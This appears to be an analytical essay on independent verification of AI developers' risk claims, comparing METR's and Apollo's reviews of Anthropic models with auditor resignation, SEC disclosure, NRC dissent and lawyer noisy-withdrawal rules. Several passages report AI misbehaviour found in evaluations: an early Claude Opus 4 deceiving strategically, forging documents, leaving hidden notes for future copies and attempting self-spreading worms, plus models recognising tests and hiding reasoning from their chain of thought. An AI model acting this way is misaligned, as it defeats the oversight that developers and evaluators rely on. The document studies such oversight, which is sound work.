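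METR also had Anthropic confirm or deny a list of assumptions about how it had trained the model. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR was satisfied with the redactions in the report itself. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned the growth in training compute between models and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

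METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* followed the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but had two major objections. One was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up.

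On balance, METR approved of all five redactions in that report, though it thought Anthropic could safely have published part of one passage. Anthropic had given "public safety" as the reason for one redaction, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate.

In May METR went further in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the argument that Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. That argument rested mainly on the same survey, and METR found several faults in it. The lowest answer to the crucial question was "<50% chance", so employees who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as those who put it at zero. The survey's title and framing also suggested which answer Anthropic hoped for. METR also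 objected that a model could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people still chose the direction.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of two pieces of evidence from outside the report, its own tests and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field in months of public use. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone.

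An auditor would have to decide here which claim it was attesting to. METR agrees that the risk is very low, which would support a clean opinion, but it rejects the claim that Anthropic's report shows this. METR's scale has no grade for this combination. It reserves "critical" for an issue that makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, so a report can fail to establish its conclusion and still receive only "significant" issues.

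The timing of publication also matters. METR could cite months of safe public use because it published months after release. A verifier asked to sign before release would not have had that evidence, and without it might well have had to disclaim an opinion.

METR published two versions of the May review. The original covers Anthropic's report as METR received it. The update covers changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response, and drops one significant issue and one minor one. The significant issue was about the survey. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but told METR in correspondence that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question. METR recommends that readers use the original.

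Readers who saw only the updated review would not have known that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In a financial audit, a company that corrects an error before publication normally gets a clean opinion, and investors never hear of the error. METR's 2025 review also left readers unable to see most of what METR had dropped, though a footnote records that an earlier draft had 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with 3 and 9 in the published text. From March 2026, METR published both versions.

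The October 2026 review was smaller. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. A reviewer who has only the report can test whether its argument is coherent but has little means of checking its facts. Auditors should normally turn down an engagement if the client's restrictions would force them to disclaim an opinion. METR accepted the limits and stated them at the top of the review, which is defensible for a commentary but would not be enough for an attestation.

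### The dissent of November 2026

Anthropic's August report kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though "with noticeably less conviction" than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is (2026). In the published text, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up of its research from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

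METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It held that the public wording, "less than two", understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was literally consistent with its central estimate, but its disclosure was inadequate because the public did not learn how close that estimate was to two, or that Anthropic itself thought the factor might already have passed two.

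Under AS 3105, inadequate disclosure is a reason to modify an opinion, and the auditor should supply the missing information in its own report where practicable. METR did something similar when it published the 1.97 figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

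METR could not do the same for most of its evidence. It published the review alongside a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it unusually deep access. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

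The public evidence supports the headline only loosely. Most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. The main published analysis, based on a composite of many benchmark scores, gives a figure of about 1.9 times. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about how hard the tasks are give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A sceptic with only the public data could therefore argue that little had changed. The sceptic would then be left disputing evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, and METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

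Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, was blunter than the organisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view that, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold had apparently been crossed already. The review's more cautious "plausible" referred to the models of mid-July, so the two statements don't conflict. Still, readers learned more about how worried METR's staff were by November from Cotra's own article than from the official review.

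### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

METR published its own reviews, but Apollo Research's dissent appeared in a document that Anthropic published in May 2025. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it deceived people strategically more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before. In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself, or tried to write self-spreading worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, publicly or internally.

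Anthropic printed this advice in the system card, the technical document it publishes with a new model. It added that the early version had been too ready to follow harmful instructions, and said it had since largely fixed the problem. Anthropic had not repeated Apollo's exact tests on later versions, but it was confident from its own tests that the final model behaved much like other models already in use.

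The card reported Apollo's findings in strong terms, and a developer that publishes advice against its own model is more credible than one that publishes only praise. But Anthropic decided where the advice appeared and what appeared beside it, and it had the last word. It also controlled the timing, releasing the card with the model on 22 May, so the public learned of the advice when the model was already on sale.

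Apollo's advice also fell short of an adverse opinion on the product because it concerned a version that Anthropic did not release. Anthropic relied on its own tests to claim that the final version was better. Buyers would have learned more from a second Apollo opinion, on the final model, than from the first.

In a later case, METR and Anthropic shared control of the wording. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, so each could refuse wording it disliked. METR also posted the summary on its own site with a note explaining each party's role. Readers of the note know that METR accepted every sentence, but not which sentences it would have written differently on its own.

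### Differing professional opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Neither Apollo's advice nor METR's reviews obliged Anthropic to answer in any set form. A procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, does require an answer. NRC staff work with security-sensitive and proprietary material that they are not allowed to publish, and they sometimes think the agency has made a dangerous mistake.

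Any NRC employee or contractor may file a differing professional opinion against an established agency position on a matter within the agency's mission. The filer sets out the position, the objection and the likely consequences if the agency does nothing. A three-person panel reviews the issue, and the filer proposes candidates for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, usually the head of the office or region concerned, who decides and must explain the decision in writing. A dissatisfied filer can appeal to the agency's top career official, the executive director for operations, or to the chairman if the office reports directly to the Commission.

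The NRC keeps the case internal while it is open. Afterwards it publishes a short summary of the outcome, and the filer can ask the agency to release the whole file without protected information. If it does, the public can read the objection, the panel's analysis and the decision together.

Michael Peck's case shows how slow this can be. Peck had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In 2013 he filed an opinion arguing that, given new findings about nearby earthquake faults, the plant should not run until its owner had shown that essential equipment could survive the shaking. The plant kept running while the agency considered the opinion, which it rejected in 2014, first at office level and then on appeal. When the agency released the file, the Associated Press had already published an account of a leaked copy.

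An AI verifier could use most of this procedure. A contract could require the developer to answer a dissent in writing by a fixed date, let the verifier choose one member of a review panel, and require both the dissent and the answer to be published with only protected details removed. The independent board committee in the White House accord could hear the appeal. But unlike the NRC, a public authority that judges its own staff's objections to its own decisions, the committee would be judging an objection to a product its company wants to sell. The appeal would also have to be much faster. A year makes some sense for a reactor licensed for decades, but a frontier model may be obsolete by then.

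### Dissent or exit

The main argument for staying is that the verifier keeps learning. In March 2026 METR wrote that all five doubtful employees in Anthropic's survey had changed their answers to negative ones. METR was able to correct this two months later because the correspondence had continued and Anthropic had told it that one of the five had never answered directly. If METR had resigned over the survey in March, the error would have remained in both its own text and Anthropic's. A question METR asked about training pressure in 2025 also led Anthropic to discover something about its own model.

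METR also got better terms by persisting. In March and again in May, it wrote that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions, and by November its terms no longer included the veto. Anthropic had publicly promised evaluators more independence before the change, so METR cannot take all the credit. But an evaluator that had left in protest would not have benefited.

Dissent also gives outsiders something specific to follow up. The House of Commons committee could ask Anthropic about the redactions because METR had announced them. Mowshowitz took up a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. After a silent exit, neither the committee nor Mowshowitz would have known what to ask for.

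However, a verifier that stays needs to be invited back. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public's interest in how the company is run, can request an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not requested one for the August report. METR therefore got its access from the company it was criticising. Funding is less of a concern, since METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026.

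A verifier that depends on a developer for access may soften its claims. METR reports that publication review changed none of its conclusions in October 2025 or October 2026, and nothing in the reviews contradicts this. But a verifier can also soften a claim before the developer sees any draft, and statements about publication review don't cover that. METR's admission that it left some unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report gives the concern some basis. Still, METR was willing to criticise its host, writing in May that Anthropic's report failed to support its conclusion.

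A harder problem is that readers can miss METR's dissent, because every review in which it gave an overall verdict on Anthropic's conclusion agrees with that conclusion. A busy reader of the May review could see that METR agrees the risk is very low and miss that it found Anthropic's case for this inadequate. Auditors put the modification in the heading, so that nobody can read a "Qualified Opinion" as a clean one. METR could do the same by giving two verdicts at the top, one on the conclusion and one on the developer's case for it. Its November review came closer, with the agreement and the objection in a single bold sentence. The press passed over the agreement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the finding that development was going about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that a dissent with a simple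 number in it can get news coverage on its own.

Dissent is also worth less if the developer can ignore it. METR raised the problem of models recognising tests in October 2025, and it was again a main objection in March 2026. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that such awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed. This is some progress, whether or not METR caused it, but acknowledging a weakness does not fix it. A verifier that keeps repeating the same objection may eventually add more to the developer's credibility by staying involved than its criticism takes away.

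On balance, staying is the better course as long as the developer answers questions honestly and the verifier can publish its objections, but not if either condition fails. The steps in ISA 705 help identify when to leave. If management and then the board refuse to provide evidence that affects the whole claim, and the verifier cannot get it another way, the verifier should leave, because a further dissent could only repeat that it does not know whether the claim is true.

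## Resigning when the departure must be disclosed

When a financial auditor leaves a listed American company, the company must tell the public within four business days. It does so under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events between regular accounts. Because the duty falls on the company, the auditor doesn't have to break a confidence to make its departure known. A company that agreed with its auditor to keep a departure quiet, as METR agreed with the developers in its 2026 pilot, would break securities law.

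The rule covers only financial auditors. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, but none would have to file anything under Item 4.01 if the outside auditor of its AI controls resigned. The rule has had roughly its present form since 1988, and much of its detail deals with ways a company might disguise why its auditor left.

### What the company must file

The four days start when the auditor resigns or declines to stand for reappointment, or when the company dismisses it. The deadline has no exceptions, according to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a checklist from the law firm Cooley. The departure can also directly harm the company's finances. Sidley, another law firm, lists debt defaults and breaches of stock exchange listing standards among the possible consequences.

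Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, sets out what the filing must contain (the online law library Chan Robles reprints the text). The company must give the date and state who ended the relationship. Cooley advises using the rule's own words ("resigned", "dismissed", "declined to stand for reelection") and avoiding phrases like "parted ways". The company must also state whether the auditor modified its opinion in either of the past two years, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the change of auditor.

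The company must then describe any disagreement with the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during the last two financial years and the months since. This covers only disagreements that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if they had not been resolved. A difference of opinion counts even if nobody argued, and so does a disagreement settled to the auditor's satisfaction. Investors may therefore first hear of a settled dispute when the auditor leaves. A difference does not count if it disappeared once the auditor had the full facts, or if it never reached the people responsible for the accounts and the audit report. A company that had no disagreements must say so.

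Item 304 also lists four "reportable events", which the company must disclose even if it and the auditor never disagreed about them. Each has a fairly close counterpart in AI testing.

| What the auditor has told the company | A possible counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|
| The controls needed for reliable accounts do not exist | The developer has no dependable record of which model version it tested |
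| The auditor can no longer rely on management's statements, or is unwilling to be associated with the accounts | The verifier has caught the developer in a false answer about how it trained the model |
| The audit needs to expand considerably, or new information might undermine the accounts if the auditor looked further, and the auditor left before doing the work | Early results suggest that the model recognises tests, and the engagement ends before the verifier can follow them up |
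| Information has come to light that materially affects the accounts or an earlier audit report, and the company has not resolved the matter | A new attack defeats the safeguards that an earlier attestation relied on, and the developer has not fixed them |

An event counts only if the auditor has told the company about it. A spoken warning is normally enough, but if the auditor resigns without mentioning its suspicions, the company has no event to report.

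Several clauses make it harder to shop for a friendlier auditor. The company must disclose whether it has let the departing auditor answer its successor's questions about a disagreement, and explain any limits. If the company consulted the successor about the disputed matter before hiring it, the company must disclose that and summarize the successor's views. If, in the year of the change or the year after, the company treats similar transactions in a way the former auditor would apparently have rejected, it must state how the former auditor's method would have changed the accounts. Under a comparable rule, a developer that replaced its verifier after a dispute over a biology test would have to disclose any consultation it had with the replacement about that test before hiring it.

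### The auditor's letter and its notice to the SEC

The company must give the departing auditor a copy of its disclosures no later than the day it files them. It must also ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the disclosures and, if not, where it disagrees. The company is supposed to obtain this letter in time to file it within ten business days of the original report, and must file it publicly within two business days of receiving it. An auditor that needs longer can send an interim letter about its main concerns. If the auditor declines to write, the company should disclose that, according to SEC staff guidance.

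This procedure would suit a verifier with confidential knowledge. The company decides which facts to publish, and the auditor then confirms or disputes them, so the auditor can contradict a false account while disclosing little itself. But if the company truthfully reports that there was no disagreement as the rule defines the term, the auditor has to agree, even if investors will draw the wrong conclusion. Item 304 offers a partial remedy. An auditor that thinks the company's account is incorrect or incomplete can have its own statement, ordinarily of up to 200 words, included in the company's annual materials for shareholders.

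A company might also fail to file, so auditors have a separate duty to notify the SEC. In June 1988 the AICPA (1988), the accountants' professional body, told the SEC's chief accountant that it had asked its SEC Practice Section to consider a rule requiring such notice. The section's rule is still in force in early December 2026. It applies only to firms that belonged to the section on 16 April 2003, according to a note in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2014).

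PCAOB's new standard, *AS 1310*, extends the duty to every registered audit firm. If the company has not filed its 8-K on time, the auditor must write to the company and the SEC within five business days of determining that the relationship has ended. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, after PCAOB (2025) postponed a package of new standards by a year. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year* lists AS 1310 among them.

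The standard requires the auditor to report that the relationship is over, but not why. The SEC's accountants read these letters for signs that an auditor should have reported an illegal act and did not. In AI testing, almost any NDA could permit a similar notice unless it kept the engagement itself secret. Even without a reason, the notice would be useful to a regulator, because a developer could not hide a departure by failing to mention it.

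### Departures without a reason

Item 304 does not require a company to give a reason for its auditor's departure, although the SEC staff's guidance on Item 4.01 refers to "the issuer's statements concerning the reasons for the change", which might suggest otherwise. If there was no disagreement or reportable event, the company can disclose only that the auditor resigned on a certain date and that neither occurred.

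SEC staff make an exception when an auditor leaves because the PCAOB has revoked its registration. According to further SEC guidance, investors need to know about the revocation to understand the rest of the disclosure. The SEC took a similar approach when it barred the audit firm BF Borgers in 2024. In a statement reprinted by Securities Lawyer 101, it allowed clients to note the ban in place of the usual letter from the auditor.

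Losing independence is not a reportable event. Suppose one auditor resigns over its fee, another because a partner has taken a job with the client, and a third because it distrusts the chief executive but has never told the company. All three companies could disclose the resignations in the same few sentences. If AI developers followed this rule, outsiders could not tell whether an evaluator had resigned over a routine conflict of interest or an unspoken doubt about a model.

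Most companies appear not to explain why they change auditors. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors, counted 1,322 American public companies that changed auditors in 2006. It found no explanation in more than 1,000 cases, or roughly three in four, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Tell the Public Why the Auditor Split* (2007). Grant Thornton, one of the largest audit firms, had urged the SEC to require a reason for every change, but the SEC has not done so.

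The Glass Lewis count includes both resignations and dismissals, and many of the changes were probably routine, since companies often switch auditors to save money. Glass Lewis also found that companies within a year of changing auditors restated their accounts or disclosed serious control weaknesses almost three times as often as companies in general. An auditor change is therefore a weak warning sign. Some of those restatements may have happened because the new auditor found errors the old one had missed, which is one reason Glass Lewis recommends changing auditors regularly.

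Those figures do not show how many resignations involved a disclosed disagreement or how often auditors disputed the company's account. Both can be counted because the filings are public. Audit Analytics' *Auditor Changes Database* covers changes since 2000 and records whether the auditor resigned, whether accounting issues were involved, and whether the auditor agreed with the company's disclosure.

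Unlike ordinary readers, the SEC can question companies about their disclosures. It received about 2,800 reports of auditor changes in fiscal 2002, the year the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, according to *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Staff reviewed every report and asked companies for more information where a filing was unclear. A thin disclosure is less of a problem when someone with legal powers reads it, but nobody with such powers reviews the departures of AI verifiers.

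Britain requires the departing auditor to write the explanation itself. Under section 519 of the Companies Act 2006, the auditor of a public interest company (broadly a listed company, a bank or an insurer) must always send the company a statement of its reasons for leaving, and its resignation has no effect without one. The auditor must also describe any connected matters that it thinks shareholders or creditors should know about. Before 2015 the Act required a vaguer statement of "circumstances". Auditors of other companies can leave without a statement at the normal end of their term. They can also do so if all their reasons are on a short list of harmless ones, such as the company being wound up, and they have no connected matters to report.

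Within 14 days the company must either send the statement to everyone entitled to receive its accounts or ask a court for permission to withhold it. The court can agree if the auditor is using the statement to give needless publicity to defamatory material. If the auditor hears of no court application within 21 days, it has another seven days to send a copy to the public companies register.

The British rule would distinguish the three resignations better than the American one. A listed company's auditor that left over its fee would have to give that reason, and one that distrusted the chief executive could not honestly claim that the fee was its only reason. But an auditor could still be evasive by raising its fee because it has come to see the client as risky, leaving when the client refuses to pay, and truthfully giving the fee as its reason. The British approach also conflicts more with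 an NDA, because the verifier would have to write the explanation from what it had learned in confidence, while under the American approach it would only have to check what the developer wrote.

### Directors who resign over a disagreement

American law requires a listed company to explain a director's resignation from its board if the director leaves because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices. Under Item 5.02(a) of Form 8-K, the company has four business days to describe the circumstances and must attach any letter the director wrote about them. It must also give the director a copy of its account and a chance to reply by letter, and it must file any reply. If a director leaves for any other reason, the company need only report the departure and its date.

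A company can be tempted to classify a disagreement as one it need not disclose. Tom Perkins resigned from Hewlett-Packard's board in 2006 in protest at how the chairman had investigated leaks to the press, and the company reported his departure without giving a reason. The SEC ruled in 2007 that it should have given one. Citing the case, SEC staff guidance now treats a dispute about how the chairman and board handled a director's suspected leak as a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices.

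This matters for AI because the White House accord calls for independent board committees. If a member of Meta's or Nvidia's committee resigned because the company planned to release a model against the outside auditor's advice, the company would have to disclose the disagreement within four business days. It would not have to disclose the auditor's own departure. The public might then learn of the auditor's concern through the director's resignation, which gives an auditor who reports only to the board some reason to put its findings in writing. But if a director knows of a serious objection and stays, the company doesn't have to disclose it under this rule.

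### Section 10A: the confidential report

A separate rule, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, applies when the auditor finds signs that the company has broken the law. Congress added it in 1995. The auditor must first determine whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must then tell management and make sure that the board's audit committee knows.

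The auditor must also report to the full board if it then concludes that the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, that management and the board have failed to take timely and appropriate action, and that it can reasonably expect this failure to justify modifying its opinion or resigning. If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice by the end of Tuesday. If the auditor has no copy by then, it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday. The auditor may also resign, but it must still send the report.

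No private party can sue the audit firm over any finding, conclusion or statement in the report it sends to the SEC, but the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one. The immunity covers only this report, so an auditor's public letter about its resignation lacks the same protection. Under the SEC rule that implements Section 10A, the confidential report does not replace the public letter, so an auditor may have to write both. It then has a good legal reason to be franker in the confidential one.

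The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests in the same way as the SEC's investigative files. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* on the rule describes them as an early warning for the agency's enforcement work and says the duty to report gives auditors more leverage to make management correct the problem.

Auditors and companies rarely reach this stage. The SEC estimates that it has received about five reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in all. The GAO counted the first 29 reports, up to May 2003. By then the SEC had brought actions against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten, and had closed the other eleven cases without formal action. A closed case was not necessarily a false alarm, since the reasons for closing included the company going out of business or fixing the problem after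 talking to the SEC.

Representatives of the AICPA told the GAO that reports are rare mainly because companies usually act once the auditor raises an illegal act with them. If so, much of Section 10A's effect comes without anyone filing a report. But the SEC had also brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, about one for every four reports it had received, so some reports were missing because auditors did not do their duty. Section 10A also requires no report if an auditor resigns before concluding that anyone broke the law, although the company may have to disclose that the auditor left with questions it had not pursued.

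For an AI verifier, the immunity would be the most useful part of Section 10A, since an NDA deters disclosure mainly through the threat of a lawsuit. The requirement of an illegal act would be the main obstacle, as it is with most American laws that override an NDA.

### Ernst & Young's resignation from Super Micro

Super Micro Computer, a California company that makes servers for AI data centres, engaged the audit firm Ernst & Young (EY) in March 2023. EY resigned on 24 October 2024 without having issued an audit report, according to a summary of the filing on Moomoo. Item 4.01 still applied, because the duty to disclose depends on the engagement and not on a signed opinion. A rule that applied only to verifiers that had already published an attestation would not have covered EY's resignation.

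EY first raised its concerns internally. In late July 2024 it told the audit committee that it was concerned about governance, internal controls and whether the company was telling it everything, and that the annual report might be late. TipRanks' *Supermicro plunges after Ernst & Young resigns as registered public accountant* quotes this part of the filing. The board appointed a special committee to investigate. Because of what it learned during that review, EY questioned whether the company was committed to integrity and whether the board could act independently of the chief executive and other managers.

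EY wrote in its resignation letter, quoted by Capital Brief, that recent information had left it unable to rely on "management's and the Audit Committee's representations" and "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". It had also concluded that it could no longer do the audit in line with the law or its professional duties. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* called the language remarkably strong.

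Most of the strong language comes almost word for word from the second reportable event in Item 304. EY added the reference to the audit committee, the part of the board that is supposed to protect an auditor from management. The standard phrase let EY give a severe and precise warning without revealing the information behind it. Readers also could not tell whether EY had made a confidential report under Section 10A.

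Super Micro filed its 8-K on Wednesday 30 October, the last day the rule allowed, so investors had traded the shares for three full days without knowing that EY had resigned. The shares fell 33 per cent, ABC News reported in *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. The company said in the 8-K that it disagreed with EY's decision to resign, that the special committee had not finished its work, and that it did not expect to restate any past accounts. It had already paid $17.5 million in 2020 to settle an SEC investigation of its accounting, without admitting or denying the allegations.

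EY agreed with only certain parts of the filing, according to the financial site Longport. This was probably routine, since departing auditors commonly confirm the statements about themselves and write that they have no basis to agree or disagree with the rest, such as a company's forecast that it will not restate its accounts.

On 2 December 2024 Super Micro announced that the special committee had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board and had concluded that the facts did not support EY's stated reasons for resigning. The committee still recommended that the company replace its chief financial officer and appoint a general counsel and a chief compliance officer. Super Micro had by then hired BDO as its new auditor. In February 2025 it filed its late annual report, in which BDO gave a clean opinion on the accounts and an adverse one on the company's internal controls.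 Super Micro did not restate earlier years.

EY had not claimed that the accounts were false, and BDO's audit suggests that investors who sold because they thought they were false were responding to a false alarm. BDO's adverse opinion supported EY's concern about controls. EY's doubts about integrity are harder to settle. The committee rejected them, but the board had appointed the committee, and EY also doubted the board's independence. A clean opinion on the figures also does not show that managers had been open with EY. EY never published the information that changed its mind, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was right to leave.

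A verifier that resigns because it no longer trusts a developer could easily cause the same misunderstanding. The public would probably think the verifier had found the model dangerous, when it meant that it could not check. If a successor with better access then attested to the same claim, people would conclude that the first verifier had been wrong. A standard phrase would reduce the risk only if readers understood it, and much of the market apparently did not in 2024.

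Super Micro also had to resolve the matter, because Nasdaq would have delisted its shares if it had not filed audited accounts. Within four months, investors had another auditor's opinion to compare with EY's letter. A developer that loses its verifier faces no such pressure to find another, so the public might never learn whether the alarm was false.

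## Noisy withdrawal: the proposals for lawyers after Sarbanes-Oxley

A lawyer who discovers a client's fraud is less free to disclose it than an auditor is. The auditor reports to investors, as the client knows, but the lawyer works for the client alone and may have to keep even the fraud confidential. Noisy withdrawal, the legal profession's compromise, lets the lawyer warn outsiders without telling them why. In 2002 the SEC proposed making it compulsory for lawyers who represent listed companies, but never did so after most commenters opposed it. An AI developer could raise many of the same objections if its verifier asked for a similar right.

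### The OPM Leasing fraud and the ABA's 1992 opinion

OPM Leasing, a New York computer-leasing company, obtained about $200 million in loans around 1980 by pledging forged or inflated leases. Its law firm, Singer Hutner, handled the paperwork for many of the loans. In 1980 one of OPM's owners admitted wrongdoing to the firm but promised to stop. The firm took advice on its ethical duties, kept the confession secret and went on closing loans, some of them fraudulent. When it resigned that autumn, it did not tell the lenders or the next law firm why. The next firm closed more fraudulent loans before the scheme collapsed.

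The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model ethics rules most states adopt in some form, was rewriting those rules as the story came out. In 1983 its delegates rejected a draft that would have let lawyers reveal a client's financial fraud, but they accepted a comment saying that the duty of confidentiality does not stop a lawyer from giving notice of a withdrawal or disaffirming an opinion or document. Under these rules, a lawyer in Singer Hutner's position could have warned the lenders but not explained why.

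The ABA's ethics committee explained the reasoning behind noisy withdrawal in Formal Opinion 92-366, which Public Citizen (2003), a consumer advocacy group, quoted in a letter to the SEC. A lawyer may not assist a client's fraud, and must withdraw if continuing to represent the client would do so. But the client might keep using work the lawyer has already done, such as an opinion letter that a bank relies on. The committee called this "a de facto continuation of the representation", even if the lawyer does nothing more. To withdraw effectively, the lawyer may therefore have to disavow the old work as well as refuse new work. If the fraud was over and the client did not intend to use the work again, the lawyer was allowed to withdraw but not to disavow the work.

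The same reasoning applies to AI verifiers. Suppose a verifier attests to a developer's claim in March and learns in June that the developer gave it false answers. If the verifier resigns quietly, the developer can keep quoting the March attestation, and readers will keep trusting it. A verifier that resigns before attesting to anything has nothing to disaffirm, unless the developer has cited its involvement as a reassurance.

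### The SEC's proposal of November 2002

After Enron collapsed, forty law professors wrote to the SEC's chairman in March 2002, urging him to make lawyers report violations of securities law to the company's board. The SEC's general counsel replied that such a change might be better left to Congress. Senator John Edwards then proposed the amendment that became Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (American Bar Association, 2002). Section 307 required the SEC to set minimum standards of conduct for lawyers who practise before it, including a rule requiring up-the-ladder reporting. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002) proposed that rule and added noisy withdrawal, which Section 307 did not expressly require.

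Under the proposal, a lawyer first had to report evidence of a material violation internally, if necessary to a committee of independent directors or the full board. The lawyer had to withdraw only if the company did not respond appropriately within a reasonable time and the lawyer reasonably believed that the violation was continuing or about to occur and was likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.

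A response was appropriate if it gave the lawyer good reason to believe that there was no violation or that the company had dealt with it. A second law firm's reasoned opinion might be enough, but a bare assurance that there was no cause for concern would not.

An outside lawyer who met these conditions had to take three steps:

1. Withdraw at once, telling the company that the reason was "professional considerations".
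2. Notify the SEC in writing within one business day of withdrawing, and give the same reason.
3. Promptly disaffirm to the SEC anything in the company's filings that the lawyer had helped to prepare and reasonably believed was, or might be, materially false or misleading.

In-house lawyers also had to notify the SEC within one business day that they intended to disaffirm, and then do so, but they did not have to resign. Roy Simon, a legal ethics expert, explained in *Proposed SEC Standards* (Simon, 2003) that they were exempt because withdrawing would mean giving up their jobs. Public Citizen wanted them to at least stop working on the matter.

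The exception separates leaving from disaffirming. An evaluator embedded at a developer has access much like an in-house lawyer's, and it may work on several claims at once. If the developer allowed it, the evaluator could disaffirm one claim and keep its access to work on the others.

If the violation was over, lawyers could take the same steps but did not have to. The line between past and continuing violations was not always clear, because a false statement in an old filing may go on misleading investors for years. The ABA complained that a lawyer hired to investigate or defend such a filing might have to disaffirm it. The same difficulty would arise with an old safety report on a model that is still on sale.

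The proposal also addressed what had gone wrong at OPM by requiring a company's chief legal officer to tell any replacement lawyer that the previous one had withdrawn for professional considerations. A lawyer who reasonably believed the company had dismissed them for reporting a violation could notify the SEC and could also disaffirm.

### What the SEC adopted, and what it left pending

The SEC received 167 comment letters by its deadline, 44 of them from abroad. In January 2003 it adopted up-the-ladder reporting and postponed its decision on noisy withdrawal. The final rule, the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), took effect that August. It does not require anyone to report outside the company, but lawyers may disclose confidential information to the SEC without the client's consent for certain purposes. According to an SEC press release (2003),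 these include preventing a violation likely to cause substantial financial injury and rectifying the consequences of a violation in which the company used the lawyer's services.

In a companion release with the same title, the SEC (2003) asked for more comments on noisy withdrawal and proposed an alternative. The lawyer would still have to withdraw, but the company would report the withdrawal, much as it reports an auditor's resignation on Form 8-K.

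| | Proposal of November 2002 | Alternative of January 2003 | Rule in force since August 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an outside lawyer withdraw over a continuing violation? | Yes, on a reasonable belief | Yes, but only on "substantial evidence" | The rule does not require it |
| Who tells the SEC? | The lawyer, within one business day | The company, in a public filing within two business days | The lawyer, if he or she chooses |
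| What does the SEC learn? | That the lawyer left for "professional considerations", and which documents the lawyer disaffirms | That the lawyer gave notice, and the related circumstances | Whatever the lawyer reasonably believes necessary |
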